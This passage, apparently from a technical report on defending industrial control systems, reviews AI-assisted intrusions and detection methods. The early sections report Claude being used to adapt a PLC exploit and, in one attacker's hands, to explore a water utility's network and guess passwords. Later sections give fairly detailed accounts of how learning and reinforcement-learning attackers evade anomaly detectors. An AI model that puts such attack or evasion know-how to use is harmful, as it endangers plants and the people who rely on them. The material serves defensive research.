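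Booz Allen sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from alarming results. In *OT Cybersecurity for Business*, it advertises laboratories that replicate real industrial equipment and software, and more than 500 security assessments of OT systems. The 16-minute figure may still be right, but it applies to one laboratory. In a working plant, the time would depend on how many connections the firewalls allow, which defences are running and whether anyone responds to their alarms.

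Booz Allen also reports in *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* that a traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval, while an automated attacker needed six minutes to take over the whole domain, the system that manages a company's computers and user accounts. These figures come from research for Vellox Striker, a Booz Allen product that simulates AI attackers, so they deserve the same caution. They also concern an office network rather than a plant. The 45 minutes start with the first alert and the six minutes may not, so the difference between them doesn't show exactly how late the defenders were.

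Even so, 45 minutes is a believable time for an alert, an investigation and an approval, and it is longer than the 26 minutes in the tank example. If an attacker entered a plant as fast as Booz Allen's models and the defenders were as slow as its security team, the approval would come almost half an hour after the attacker reached the control network.

Researchers with less commercial interest have also found that automation saves a lot of time. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used a program called ALOHA to rehearse an attack of more than 100 steps against a simulated water treatment plant and strengthen the plant's defences (PNNL, 2026). This took three hours, whereas reconstructing such an attack would normally take weeks. One of the researchers estimates that a small step that takes a person several minutes might take the program a millisecond. The three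 hours were for a defensive exercise, not a break-in, but attackers could automate the same work.

### Exploiting a controller

Breaking into the controllers themselves has been harder for AI models. In 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout had a working exploit for one PLC made by WAGO. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to run an attacker's code. The researchers tried to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt it to a similar WAGO PLC with the same flaw.

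Claude could use the PLC and the usual analysis tools directly, but it needed a lot of help. One session misidentified the vulnerable code and produced an exploit that did not work. Later sessions followed false leads until they filled the context window. The researchers switched to a stronger version, Claude Opus 4.6, pointed it to the right place in the code and helped it interpret what it found. The final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

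The remaining work went much faster once Claude could run harmless code on the PLC. Claude then took 12 minutes to produce two programs that sent network messages from the device. In a separate session, the researchers asked it to extend these into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely. One attempt wrote data to the wrong part of memory and permanently disabled the device.

This experiment shows a real but probably temporary limit. It covered one exploit for one device, and stronger models appeared before the end of the year. Many attacks on plants also need no exploit, because PLCs often accept ordinary engineering commands from anyone who can reach them over the network.

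The PLC crashed repeatedly while Claude tested its exploits, so a monitor that counted unexpected restarts would have had many chances to raise an alarm. Forescout recommends watching for repeated crashes. But an automated attacker can also destroy equipment by mistake, and such accidents are unlikely to appear on a list of known attacks.

### AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory

The most detailed public case concerns the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico. In *AI in the Breach*, the security company Dragos analysed more than 350 files, mostly AI-written scripts, from an unknown attacker who compromised several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusions and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

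The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Within hours, Claude found a server that linked the office network to plant systems and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no previous interest in OT. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the plant's control systems.

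Process detectors would have had nothing to detect, because no reading or command changed. But the attack was fast and not at all stealthy, and a simple limit on failed logins should have caught its large automated attempt to guess one server's password.

The speed of adaptation is more worrying. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules and kept revising it as parts failed. Another tool, for controlling compromised machines, went from basic to professional in two days, so a security team that updates its detection rules once a week would not have kept up.

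Dragos reports that it has not observed AI systems disrupting infrastructure on their own, and that the models added no new ICS techniques. These findings do not help Dragos sell OT monitoring, so they are more convincing than its conclusion that plants need more of it.

A later advisory on Siemens industrial controllers (PLCs), which NSA (2026) announced on 19 August, describes attackers who use AI to write scripts that look like legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a PLC's memory and its control program. The agencies believe that the attackers are exploring their targets and testing techniques to prepare for later disruption. They do not report any physical damage to plants from these scripts.

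This activity might be hard for a network-traffic detector to recognise, because the scripts use the same public software library as ordinary monitoring tools and their messages follow the normal Siemens protocol. The agencies therefore recommend also checking the context, such as whether a connection comes from an engineering workstation and whether somebody approved the change. An attacker who takes over an approved workstation during a maintenance period would pass both checks.

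By late 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to numerous AI-assisted intrusions at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, according to its report *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). Agentic offensive frameworks are programs in which AI agents carry out stages of an attack automatically. CISA finds that they let intruders attack more organisations, faster and by more routes, but do not change the techniques or flaws that intruders use.

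If the techniques are the same, lists of known attacks keep much of their value. More frequent attacks also make each alarm more likely to be genuine. In Axelsson's example, ten times as many intrusions would raise the share of genuine alarms from 2% to about 17%. But operators would still have at least as many alarms to check, and less time to respond to each genuine one.

None of these sources documents an AI-run attack that physically damaged a working plant. Forescout mentions recent attacks on exposed PLCs that disrupted operations at US water facilities, but it cites them as examples of damage without sophisticated exploits and does not attribute them to AI.

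### Automatic responses and false alarms

If people cannot respond in time, software could act on the alarm instead. In the tank example, a program that stopped the pump as soon as the detector raised its alarm would have left the water at 0.62 m and prevented the spill.

The same program can do harm when the alarm is false. Suppose the level really is 0.5 m and the outlet is open, so the tank supplies 2 litres a second to the next stage. With the pump off, the level falls by 1 mm a second and the tank is empty in a little over eight minutes. If the operator takes 26 minutes to review the alarm and get permission to restart the pump, the next stage runs dry for about 18 minutes. Automation removes the human delay in responding to an attack, but not the delay in correcting a false alarm.

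Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained a program to weigh these risks. They built a software replica of a network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the program receives six packet counts from different parts of the network. It can then do nothing, restart one supervisory computer, restart the process in one tank, or restart everything. A restart also changes the device's password and network address to lock the attacker out.

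The program cannot observe the attacker directly, so it keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them with each new set of counts. If 150 of the guesses include a corrupted tank process, it estimates the probability of corruption at 30%. Le and Stadler used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find the responses with the lowest total cost. They set the costs as follows:

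| Event or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a supervisory computer | 0.2 per period |
| Attacker has broken into it | 1.5 per period |
| Attacker has learned from it how to control the PLCs | 3.5 per period |
| Attacker has corrupted a tank process | 10 per period |
| Restart of one supervisory computer | 2 |
| Restart of one tank process | 3 |
| Restart of everything | 12 |

These numbers largely determine how readily the program interrupts a healthy process. In a simplified version of the decision, let p be the probability that a tank process is corrupted and n the number of periods the corruption would last without a restart. A restart is worthwhile if

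p × 10 × n > 3

If the corruption would last for ten periods, or five minutes, a probability of just over 3% is enough to justify the program restarting the tank, even though the process is almost certainly healthy. At a plant where a restart ruined a batch of product and cost 90 on the same scale, the probability would have to exceed 90%.

Le and Stadler tested the program against three simulated attackers. One took the shortest route to the tanks, another explored the network first, and the third avoided recently restarted devices. The program's total cost came close to that of an idealised version with full knowledge of the network's state and the attacker's actions. In simulation, it also consistently outperformed a simple rule that restarts a component when the expected damage passes a threshold.

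This is a promising result for a difficult problem, since six packet counts contain very little information. However, Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the program updates its guesses with a model that includes the attacker's behaviour. A real defender would not have that model. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they did not test other networks or types of attack and have not yet accounted for operational safety.

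The test also included an attacker in every 50-minute session, whereas a real plant may go months without one. The total cost does not show how many restarts were needless. Even if only 0.1% of the program's decisions were needless restarts, they would interrupt the plant about three times a day.

In the simulation, a restart also returns a corrupted tank to normal at once. Restarting a real system would not put spilled water back in the tank, and restarting a chemical reactor's controller at the wrong moment could be more dangerous than the intrusion. The new network addresses would also cause trouble, because a traffic detector with an older baseline would classify the restarted devices as unknown.

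An attacker who knows about the program might be able to cause an outage without reaching the tanks. Packet counts are easy to increase from a compromised office computer, so the attacker could imitate the traffic of an intrusion until the program caused the outage by restarting the process. The experiment did not test this, because its adaptive attacker only avoided restarts.

Plants can limit this risk by automating only actions that do little harm when the alarm is false. For example, blocking new remote connections for ten minutes would usually let the PLCs keep controlling the process. It would slow an attacker who was still looking for a way in, but would not stop false readings from a sensor that an attacker already controlled. Forescout recommends that organisations decide in advance which responses to automate, within what limits, and how to reverse them. Pogorelec suggests using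 Le and Stadler's method more cautiously, by showing operators the estimated probability that an attacker has broken into each machine and leaving the decision to them. That could shorten the investigation, but the operators would still need time to act.

Another approach is to slow the attacker down. Sant-Miller's *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* traces this to 1986, when the astronomer Clifford Stoll used a directory of invented defence documents to keep an intruder connected to a computer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Booz Allen, which published the article, now sells a version for AI attackers called Vellox Labs Guile. According to ExecutiveBiz, it plants misleading cues that lead AI agents away from important systems and records what the agents do.

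Decoys suit a plant better than automatic restarts in one respect, because a false alarm from a decoy does not interrupt production. False alarms should also be rare, since legitimate users have little reason to touch a decoy. But the evidence that decoys work against AI attackers comes mainly from a company that sells them. An attacker who watched the network for long enough might also notice that a decoy controller never exchanged data with the rest of the plant.

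## Watermarks, setpoint changes and independent measurements

A decoy can mislead an attacker who is still exploring the network, but it does nothing about a sensor that already reports false readings. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, describe an attacker who controls a plant's only sensor and knows both the plant's equations and the control rule. The controller calculates each command from the sensor's readings, so the attacker can work out every command and report readings from a simulated healthy plant. No test on the residual can detect false readings that leave the residual's distribution unchanged (see the section on alarm thresholds).

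A detector can expose this attacker only by using information the attacker lacks. The defender can create such information by adding a secret signal to the commands, or get it from a measurement the attacker cannot change.

### A secret signal in the command

In 2009 the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to the control command. A healthy plant responds to the signal, so the sensors register its effects. Replayed readings contain no trace of it, because the attacker recorded them before the controller generated it. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, restates the theory for linear plants of any size. The one-sensor plant from the section on alarm thresholds is enough to show how it works.

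That plant has F = 0.9, a filter gain L of 0.5 and a residual with a variance of 1. Suppose that a command of 1 raises the state by 1, and that the controller sends

u(k) = −0.2 x̂(k) + e(k)

where e is the watermark, a fresh random number at every step with an average of zero and a variance of Q. During a replay, the filter receives old readings, which the attacker recorded when the estimate was x̂′ and the watermark was e′. Let D be the difference between the current estimate and the old one. Then

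D(k+1) = 0.2 D(k) + e(k) − e′(k)

current residual = old residual − D

The factor 0.2 is 0.9 minus 0.2 for the controller and 0.5 for the filter. Without a watermark, D shrinks by 80% at every step, so the residual soon matches the one from the recording and a chi-squared detector raises no more alarms than usual. In some plants the factor is larger than 1, so D grows and the detector catches the replay without a watermark.

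With a watermark, D never dies out, and the average chi-squared score during a replay settles at

1 + 2Q / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 1 + 2.08 Q

In normal operation the average stays at 1, because the filter's prediction includes e. The 2 appears in the formula because the replayed readings lack the current watermark and also contain an old one. An attacker who records a watermarked plant is therefore easier to catch than one who made the recording before the watermark was added.

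Unfortunately, the real process responds to the watermark too. The following table shows the trade-off for a detector that adds up 20 scores and has a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Standard deviation of the watermark | Standard deviation of the controlled state | Average score during a replay | Chance of an alarm after 20 replayed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.52 | About 21% |
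| 1 | 1.73 | 3.08 | About 90% |

At one sample every 30 seconds, 20 samples take ten minutes. With the weaker watermark, the detector would catch about 77% of replays if it added up 100 samples, but that would take 50 minutes. A stronger watermark would shorten the wait but worsen control quality.

Liu and colleagues show that the extra control cost and the rise in the score are both proportional to the watermark's variance. If a plant has several actuators, the designer can choose combinations of movements that show up more clearly for the same control cost. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the design problem as maximizing the probability of detection within a fixed limit on lost performance.

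Comparing the residual with the watermark can also improve detection. In normal operation the two are unrelated, but during a replay the residual contains the previous step's watermark with its sign reversed.

### From replays to any false reading

Satchidanandan and Kumar extended the idea to attackers who invent their readings. For a plant with one sensor, their method, dynamic watermarking, uses two tests:

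1. Subtract the predicted effect of the whole command, including the watermark. The variance of what remains should equal that of the plant's own noise.
2. Subtract the predicted effect of the command without the watermark. The variance of what remains should equal that of the noise plus that of the watermark's effect.

Suppose the noise and the watermark's effect each have a variance of 1. An attacker who sees the genuine readings can work out the sum of the two but cannot separate them, so the best guess for the noise is half the sum. Subtracting this guess also removes part of the watermark, so when the attacker adds fresh noise with a variance of 1, the first test gives 1.5 instead of 1, and the second gives 1.5 instead of 2.

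Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if false readings pass both tests indefinitely, the average squared distortion they add is zero. Because this result concerns an infinitely long test, an attacker could still distort the readings in short bursts that disappear in a long average. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore recommend repeating the tests over windows of limited length.

The proof does not require trust in the sensors, but it assumes that the actuators apply the commands they receive, that nobody but the defender can read the watermark, and that the defender knows the plant's linear equations. If the plant's noise is not Gaussian, the method needs a watermark as strong as the noise, which raises the standard deviation of the total disturbance by 41%.

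Liu and colleagues also describe a version that does not disturb the process. A filter at each sensor alters the readings in a secret way, and a matching filter at the controller restores them, so control performance does not suffer. However, this protects a reading only after it has passed through the sensor's filter. If an attacker tampers with the sensor itself, the filter adds a valid watermark to a false reading.

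### Watermarks on real equipment

Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tried a watermark on WADI, the water distribution testbed. They moved the inlet valves of six consumer tanks to random positions between 25% and 45% open, a range that still met demand on average. Below 20%, moving a valve hardly changed the flow, and above 45% the flow was already close to its maximum. They also had to hold each position long enough for the flow to settle.

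With 250 samples, their test detected every replay for five of the tanks and 71% of replays for the sixth. With ten samples, detection rates ranged from 53% to 88%. They give no false-alarm rates for these trials. They replayed data recorded without a watermark, and did not test an attacker who records the plant while the watermark is active.

The trial also revealed practical drawbacks. Frequent movement uses energy and wears out valves, while infrequent movement gives an attacker longer to learn the current position. On/off equipment is a more basic obstacle, because a pump that can only run or stop, like the one that feeds the example tank, can't be adjusted by a small random amount.

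An earlier testbed study, *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems. From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (2017), found that a fixed watermark exposed replays almost immediately. Against a more capable attacker, a watermark whose statistics changed over time worked better than a fixed one. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the watermark while a machine tool is operating.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (November 2026) tested a watermark by replaying old images to a camera-based controller. The detector caught none of 30 replays without the watermark and 29 with it, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. However, the watermark also raised the number of attack-free episodes with a false alarm from zero to six out of 30. That rate is too high for any control room, though a stricter threshold might reduce it while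 missing more replays.

Nuclear researchers have been more reluctant to disturb the process. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025) objects that watermarks make control less efficient, and that without real-world data nobody can properly measure how many attacks they miss. A related study, *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025), obtained such data for passive detectors by injecting replays into signals from PUR-1, a small working research reactor at Purdue University whose monitoring system records more than 2,000 parameters. The test was more realistic than a simulation, but it did not include a watermark.

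### Changing the setpoint

Most watermarking methods need the plant's equations. Dai, He and colleagues, in *Revealing Ongoing Sensor Attacks in Industrial Control System via Setpoint Modification*, avoid this requirement by varying the setpoint, the value a controller is set to maintain. Plants often keep their setpoints constant for long periods, so a detector trained on their data learns little about how readings respond to setpoint changes. If the setpoint for a reactor's level moves from 65% to 65.4%, a replayed reading will not follow it as a genuine one should.

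Dai and colleagues prove that, for a linear plant with a standard controller, a random setpoint change acts like a watermark on the command. Their practical version needs no equations. Engineers measure how much each controlled reading normally varies, scale the random changes to that variation and apply a new change every hour. They then train an ordinary anomaly detector on 72 hours of data, including the setpoints. They can leave out setpoints critical for safety or product quality.

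The tests used the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, with a sample every 36 seconds. The first nine attacks all affected the reactor level reading. Three cut it off, so that the controller fell back on the past average. Three replayed readings that were 4, 8 or 17 hours old, and three substituted random values with similar statistics. These are the average results for TranAD, a detector based on a transformer:

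| Attack | AUC, constant setpoint | AUC, changing setpoint | Time to detection, constant | Time to detection, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading cut off | 0.925 | 0.931 | 3.6 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Replay | 0.871 | 0.985 | 5.7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Random values | 0.952 | 0.996 | 2.6 hours | 0.6 hours |

The setpoint changes clearly helped against replays and random values. But even the faster replay detection took well over an hour, which might be soon enough for a slow chemical process but is too slow for a tank that overflows in ten minutes. The detection times also depend on the alarm threshold, and Dai and colleagues do not report the corresponding false-alarm rates.

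The defender had an advantage in this first test because the changing setpoint belonged to the sensor under attack. In a second test, the attacker could choose among seven sensors, and the defender varied all seven identified setpoints by smaller amounts. The average AUC over 15 attacks rose only from 0.63 to 0.69, with eleven attacks becoming easier to detect and four becoming harder. For a delayed production reading, the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.99, but for a cut-off level reading in another vessel, it fell from 0.57 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

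Changing the reactor level setpoint barely affected production. Average output stayed at 22.89 cubic metres an hour, and its standard deviation rose from 0.11 to 0.12. Running costs rose from $113.92 to $113.94 an hour, which the paper reports as a 2.42% increase, but the figures imply about 0.02%. These results cover changes to only one setpoint, so the effect of varying all seven remains unknown.

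The method works only if the attacker cannot read the setpoints. Dai and colleagues assume that only the operator's station and the controller can read them. In many plants these two communicate over the supervisory network, where an intruder may already be listening.

### Attackers who learn the plant first

Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, study an attacker who can read and replace both the sensor readings and the commands, but does not yet know how the plant behaves. Their simplest plant obeys

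x(k+1) = a x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

where w is noise and the attacker has to discover a. For the first L steps the attacker only observes, and then calculates the value of a that best explains how each reading and command led to the next reading. Call this estimate â. In the second phase, the attacker sends harmful commands to the plant and gives the controller readings from a simulation:

false reading(k+1) = â × false reading(k) + u(k) + simulated noise

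Here u is the command the controller has just issued, including any watermark. The false readings therefore respond to the watermark as a real plant would, so they pass a watermark test. Only the error in â can reveal the attack, because it adds (â − a) × false reading to the residual.

The detector checks whether the residual's variance is within δ of its normal value. In a long test, the attacker goes undetected if

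(â − a)² × average squared false reading < δ

In one of the simulations, a was 1, the noise variance was 1 and δ was 0.1. The attacker could then be wrong about a by up to 31%. Khojasteh and colleagues prove that the probability of deceiving the detector is at least

1 − 2 / (1 + δβ)^(L/2)

where β is one divided by the average squared false reading. With these settings, the guaranteed probability is about 22% after 20 steps of observation, 81% after 50 and 98% after 100. At one sample every 30 seconds, 100 steps take 50 minutes. In simulation, an attacker who had observed only eight steps was more successful than one who replayed a 20-step recording.

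A stricter test would slow the attacker down. If δ were 0.01, the attacker would need roughly ten times as many observations for the same guarantee. But the measured variance also fluctuates in normal operation, so the defender would need a test window a hundred times as long to keep the same bound on false alarms.

There is also an upper limit on deception that holds for any learning method. If a could lie anywhere between −R and R, the probability is at most

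(I + 1) / log₂(R / √(δβ))

where I is the information, in bits, that the attacker's observations contain about a. This limit is reassuring only if the attacker starts with very little idea of how the plant behaves. In the example that Khojasteh and colleagues give, R is 0.9 and the denominator is about 1.4, so the limit exceeds 100% once the attacker has learned half a bit.

As a defence, Khojasteh and colleagues add a secret signal to the commands during the learning phase to make it harder for the attacker to estimate the system parameter *a*. The attacker sees the total command, so the signal cannot authenticate the readings as a watermark does. In a simulation, random signals with 9 and 16 times the variance of the noise lowered the attacker's success rate for a given observation time.

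The two signals would make control much worse, raising the state's standard deviation from the 1 that the controller in that simulation maintained without a signal to 3.2 and 4.1. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from slower learning, because a stronger signal also makes the false readings larger, which magnifies any error remaining in â.

Random noise can even help the attacker, because it makes the plant move more and so reveal more about its dynamics. Khojasteh and colleagues therefore derive a condition for a useful signal, which in effect must shrink the part of each reading that depends on a. Such a signal lowered the deception rate in another simulation, again at a higher control cost. The condition also conflicts with ordinary watermarks, which move the plant on purpose and could give an eavesdropper better data to learn from.

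The defender can also keep changing what the attacker has to learn, a "moving target" approach that Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss alongside watermarking. For example, the defender might link extra, secret variables to the ordinary ones and change the links faster than an attacker can estimate them. The defender then has to trust that the attacker cannot obtain the schedule of changes, for instance from the controller itself.

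### Evidence from outside the attacker's reach

Independent measurements do not require the defender to disturb the process. They also rest on assumptions about the attacker, but different ones:

| Evidence | Use on the water tank | What the defender has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fingerprint | Check that the level signal has the peculiarities of that particular sensor | Nobody can copy the peculiarities or attach them to false values |
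| Separately wired sensor | Fit a float switch near the rim with its own cable to the pump | The attacker has not reached the switch, its cable or its manufacturer |
| Physical invariant | Compare the change in volume with inflow minus outflow | The attacker controls too few readings to balance the equation |
| Side channel | Measure the electric current in the pump's motor | The current meter is out of reach, and the current reveals what the pump is doing |

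**Fingerprints.** Two sensors of the same model differ slightly in their noise, and a detector can learn each sensor's pattern, or fingerprint, but an attacker may be able to learn it too. In *Diagnostics Using Nuclear Plant Cyber Attack Analysis Toolkit* (2023), one diagnostic method was accurate on most simulated attacks but missed one whose artificial noise imitated the simulator's own. A replay is even harder to catch this way because the recording carries the real sensor's fingerprint. Ahmed and colleagues add that a device's noise may change with wear, so the fingerprint needs updating, and an attacker might poison the updates.

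A physically unclonable function (PUF) offers a stronger form of identification. It derives an identifier from tiny manufacturing differences in hardware, which are very difficult to reproduce. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a simulated PUF to validate sensors in a simulated water tank system with a real PLC. The experiment shows how the parts work together but gives little evidence of how well a real PUF would resist an attacker.

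**Separate sensors.** In the earlier example, an attacker froze the reported level at 0.5 m and the tank overflowed after ten minutes, long before the operator could act. A float switch at 1 m would trip after a little over eight minutes. If it cut the pump's power directly, it would prevent the spill without a detector or an operator. But it would not stop an attacker from draining the tank or holding the level at a wrong value below 1 m.

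Separate wiring also does not help if the sensor was compromised before installation. *SenTrojan* (2026) built hidden circuits into several types of sensor, which an attacker can activate with a remote signal. Activation succeeded in 82% to 100% of attempts. The signal could make one tilt sensor report an angle wrong by up to 159°, but it did not affect an unmodified sensor. Buying the second sensor from a different manufacturer reduces the risk that both contain the same circuit.

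**Invariants.** A physical invariant is a relation that holds however the plant operates, such as the tank's water balance. Unlike a learned baseline, it stays valid when the plant changes products. If an attacker controls only the level reading and freezes it while the flow meters show water coming in, the readings violate the balance. An attacker who also controls the inflow reading can report a flow that matches the false level, so that the balance holds.

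Measurement error leaves room for slow attacks even if the flow readings are genuine. Suppose the inflow meter is accurate to 1%. At 2 litres a second, the defender has to tolerate an unexplained change of 0.01 mm a second in the level. An attacker who stays within this tolerance can hide a rise of 36 mm an hour, enough to take the tank from 0.5 m to its rim at 1.1 m in about 17 hours. Someone who compared a simple gauge on the side of the tank with the reported level every eight hours would find a difference of at most about 29 cm at the first check, well before the tank overflowed.

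Invariants can also protect a detector's training data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) uses data from SWaT and HAI to apply a physics-based check to the training data that participants submit to a shared detector, before that data is accepted. According to the paper, nobody had studied such a check on these testbeds before. The check should stop crude poisoning, but false data that respects the physical limits is harder to catch, for the same reason as the slow rise in the tank.

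**Side channels.** Equipment also produces physical signals that the control system does not use, such as heat, sound, vibration and electric current. In one of Urbina and colleagues' trials on SWaT, a compromised pump kept adding acid while its reported status was off. A current meter on the pump's supply cable, connected to a separate recorder, would have shown immediately that the pump was running. It would not have exposed their forged pH reading, because in that attack the pump was correctly following a command that the false reading had caused. The current also changes with the motor's load, so detecting more than whether the pump is on or off requires its own baseline.

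## Detectors trained against attackers, and detectors with guarantees

Watermarks and independent sensors provide evidence that is hard to forge, but many plants have neither. Engineers at those plants can still train a detector against simulated attackers, or choose an alarm threshold with a mathematical guarantee.

### The min-max problem

An attacker who knows the detector looks for the most harmful action that stays below the alarm threshold. The defender wants the detector that makes this harm as small as possible:

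minimise over detectors d: [ the largest harm(a) over all attacks a with score_d(a) ≤ threshold ]

The defender also has to stay within the false-alarm budget. Otherwise the best solution would be a detector that always raises an alarm.

Nobody can search every possible attack on a neural detector, so researchers approximate the solution with adversarial training. They train an attacker against the current detector, retrain the detector on the attacks it missed, and repeat.

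Taking turns can go wrong even in a very small example. Suppose a tank's defender can choose among three settings with the same false-alarm rate, and the attacker can falsify the level suddenly or slowly. The table gives the largest hidden error in centimetres:

| Detector setting | Sudden attack | Slow attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for sudden attacks | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Tuned for slow attacks | 8 | 3 | 8 |
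| Compromise | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the last attack was slow, the defender retrains and chooses the second setting, which cuts the error from 10 cm to 3 cm. The attacker then switches to sudden attacks, which cause an error of 8 cm. The defender retrains and chooses the first setting, and the attacker returns to slow attacks, which cause an error of 10 cm. Each retraining looks successful when the defender tests it on the previous attack, but the attacker's next attack always causes an error of 8 or 10 cm. The defender never finds the compromise setting because it is never the best answer to the latest attack. The defender would find it by training on both kinds of attack together, because it has the lowest average error.

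### What a fair test requires

The example shows why a new detector's success against attacks designed for the old one is weak evidence of robustness, since such a test only measures whether those attacks still work. In a fair test, the defender first finishes the detector, including its threshold, and the attacker then trains against it until further training brings no improvement.

The false-alarm rate has to stay fixed, and the tester should measure it on normal data not used in training. Retraining on subtle attacks can make a detector flag more of both attacks and normal operation, which raises the detection rate without making the detector better at telling them apart. The test should also measure damage, as Urbina and colleagues argued, because an attacker who evades the detector only by doing almost nothing has not defeated it.

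Testers should include a white-box attacker, which knows everything about the detector. It can always ignore the extra knowledge, so if a black-box attacker does more damage, the white-box search was too weak and its result is weak evidence of the detector's robustness. Testers should also include at least one attacker that uses a different search method from the one used to train the defender, and keep whole types of attack out of training. In the experiments by Kus and colleagues, holding back whole attack types revealed a problem that holding back a few examples would have hidden.

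### A trained attacker on a liquid-mixing plant

In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and tested it on a physical testbed, which pumps liquids from two reservoirs into a mixing tank under the control of a Siemens PLC. The attacker sits between the PLC and the valves and sensors, where it can delay messages but not change their contents. It aims to slowly wear out the valves and spoil the mixture without triggering an alarm.

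The attacker consists of two programs. A scheduler decides when to act and how long the delays should last, and a disturber picks the messages to delay. Both learn from the reward

reward = 0.55 × disturbance + 0.45 × (1 − detectability)

A single program that made all the decisions needed 1,200 training episodes instead of 450 and was much easier to detect. The researchers trained the attacker in a simulation, against detectors they had built for the purpose, and then tested it on the real equipment against new detectors that used different features.

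The five detectors were neural networks: a DenseNet, a CNN, a ResNet, an LSTM and a transformer. They flagged 84% to 99% of samples attacked with crude, random delays. Pasikhani and colleagues report that the trained attacker reduced this detection rate by 17.34% to 27.61% in the black-box setting, 28.96% to 69.24% in the grey-box setting and up to 99.95% in the white-box setting. The grey-box attacker knew the types of detector in use and the usual ways of preparing their data, but not their weights or thresholds.

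These percentages are relative to the detection rate for random delays. For example, the ResNet's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 69.8%, a relative fall of 29.8%, so the published black-box range is slightly too narrow. The 69.24% figure is also doubtful, because it depends on a detection rate of 29.41% for the CNN. The precision and F1 score published beside that rate imply about 59.4%, so 29.41% is probably a misprint. The next largest grey-box fall is 68.41%.

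The following table gives the detection rates for the slow version of the attack, before and after adversarial training:

| Attacker | Before | Relative fall from random delays | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 69–70% | 17–30% | 68–71% |
| Grey-box | 28–37% | 59–68% | 43–50% |
| White-box | 0.05–0.10% | 99.9% | 5–7% |

The precision figures make the black-box result harder to interpret. With random delays, 99.7% of the ResNet's alarms were genuine, but with the trained attacker only 51% were. Missing more attacks alone would have lowered this only to about 99.6%, so either the second test contained a far smaller share of attacks or the new detectors raised many more false alarms in the changed setting. If they raised more false alarms, some of the fall in the detection rate may also be due to the changed setting rather than the attacker's skill.

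The slow attack did modest damage, as intended. It made the plant miss its setpoints by about 3%, increased actuator movements by 7.9% and cut production by 4.1%. A more aggressive version caused a 9% setpoint error and 17.1% more actuator movements. Delays that followed simpler rules, such as regular bursts, were easier to detect. In one comparison, the detectors flagged 41% to 58% of samples from four such attacks, but only 18% from the slow attack.

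The attacker also worked in three simulated factories, including an assembly line, without further training. There the detectors flagged 28% to 30% of samples from the slow black-box attack and 12% to 14% from the white-box one. Knowing the detector made much less difference than it had on the original plant.

### How much the hardening helped

Pasikhani and colleagues then turned the attacker into a training partner for the detectors. They describe this as a min-max game in which the attacker maximises, and the defender minimises,

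L = attacker's gain − defender's detection performance

In the paper's simple formula, the first term depends only on the attacker's behaviour and the second only on the detector, so if the formula were taken literally, neither side would have a reason to respond to the other. In the actual training, they do respond to each other, because the attacker's reward includes how detectable its attacks are and the detector retrains on the attacks it missed.

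After 100 rounds, F1 scores for the aggressive black-box attack had risen by 9% to 14%. The detection rate for the slow black-box attack hardly changed, so the improvement there was mainly due to fewer false alarms. Hardening helped most in the grey-box setting. The white-box attacker still evaded detection on at least 93% of slow-attack samples, so a plant relying on these detectors would also have to keep their weights and thresholds secret.

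Another experiment compared several defences, averaging over the kinds of attack. A combination of three networks detected 33% of attacked samples. Adjusting the thresholds to recent conditions and filtering the input raised this to 39%. Adversarial training brought it to 49% with a static attacker but only 45% with an adaptive one. The best combination, which added a detector trained by reinforcement learning, reached 52%. The published comparison gives no false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a control room.

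The study left out detectors based on physical invariants and side channels. An invariant might not have helped much, because the delayed readings are genuine and the water balance would still nearly hold. A separate counter on each valve seems more promising. If a valve normally moves 1,000 times a day, the slow attack would add about 79 movements, which should stand out if production is steady. Pasikhani and colleagues suggest a low-overhead safeguard in which the PLC checks how far each response lags behind its command.

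### A defender that evolves

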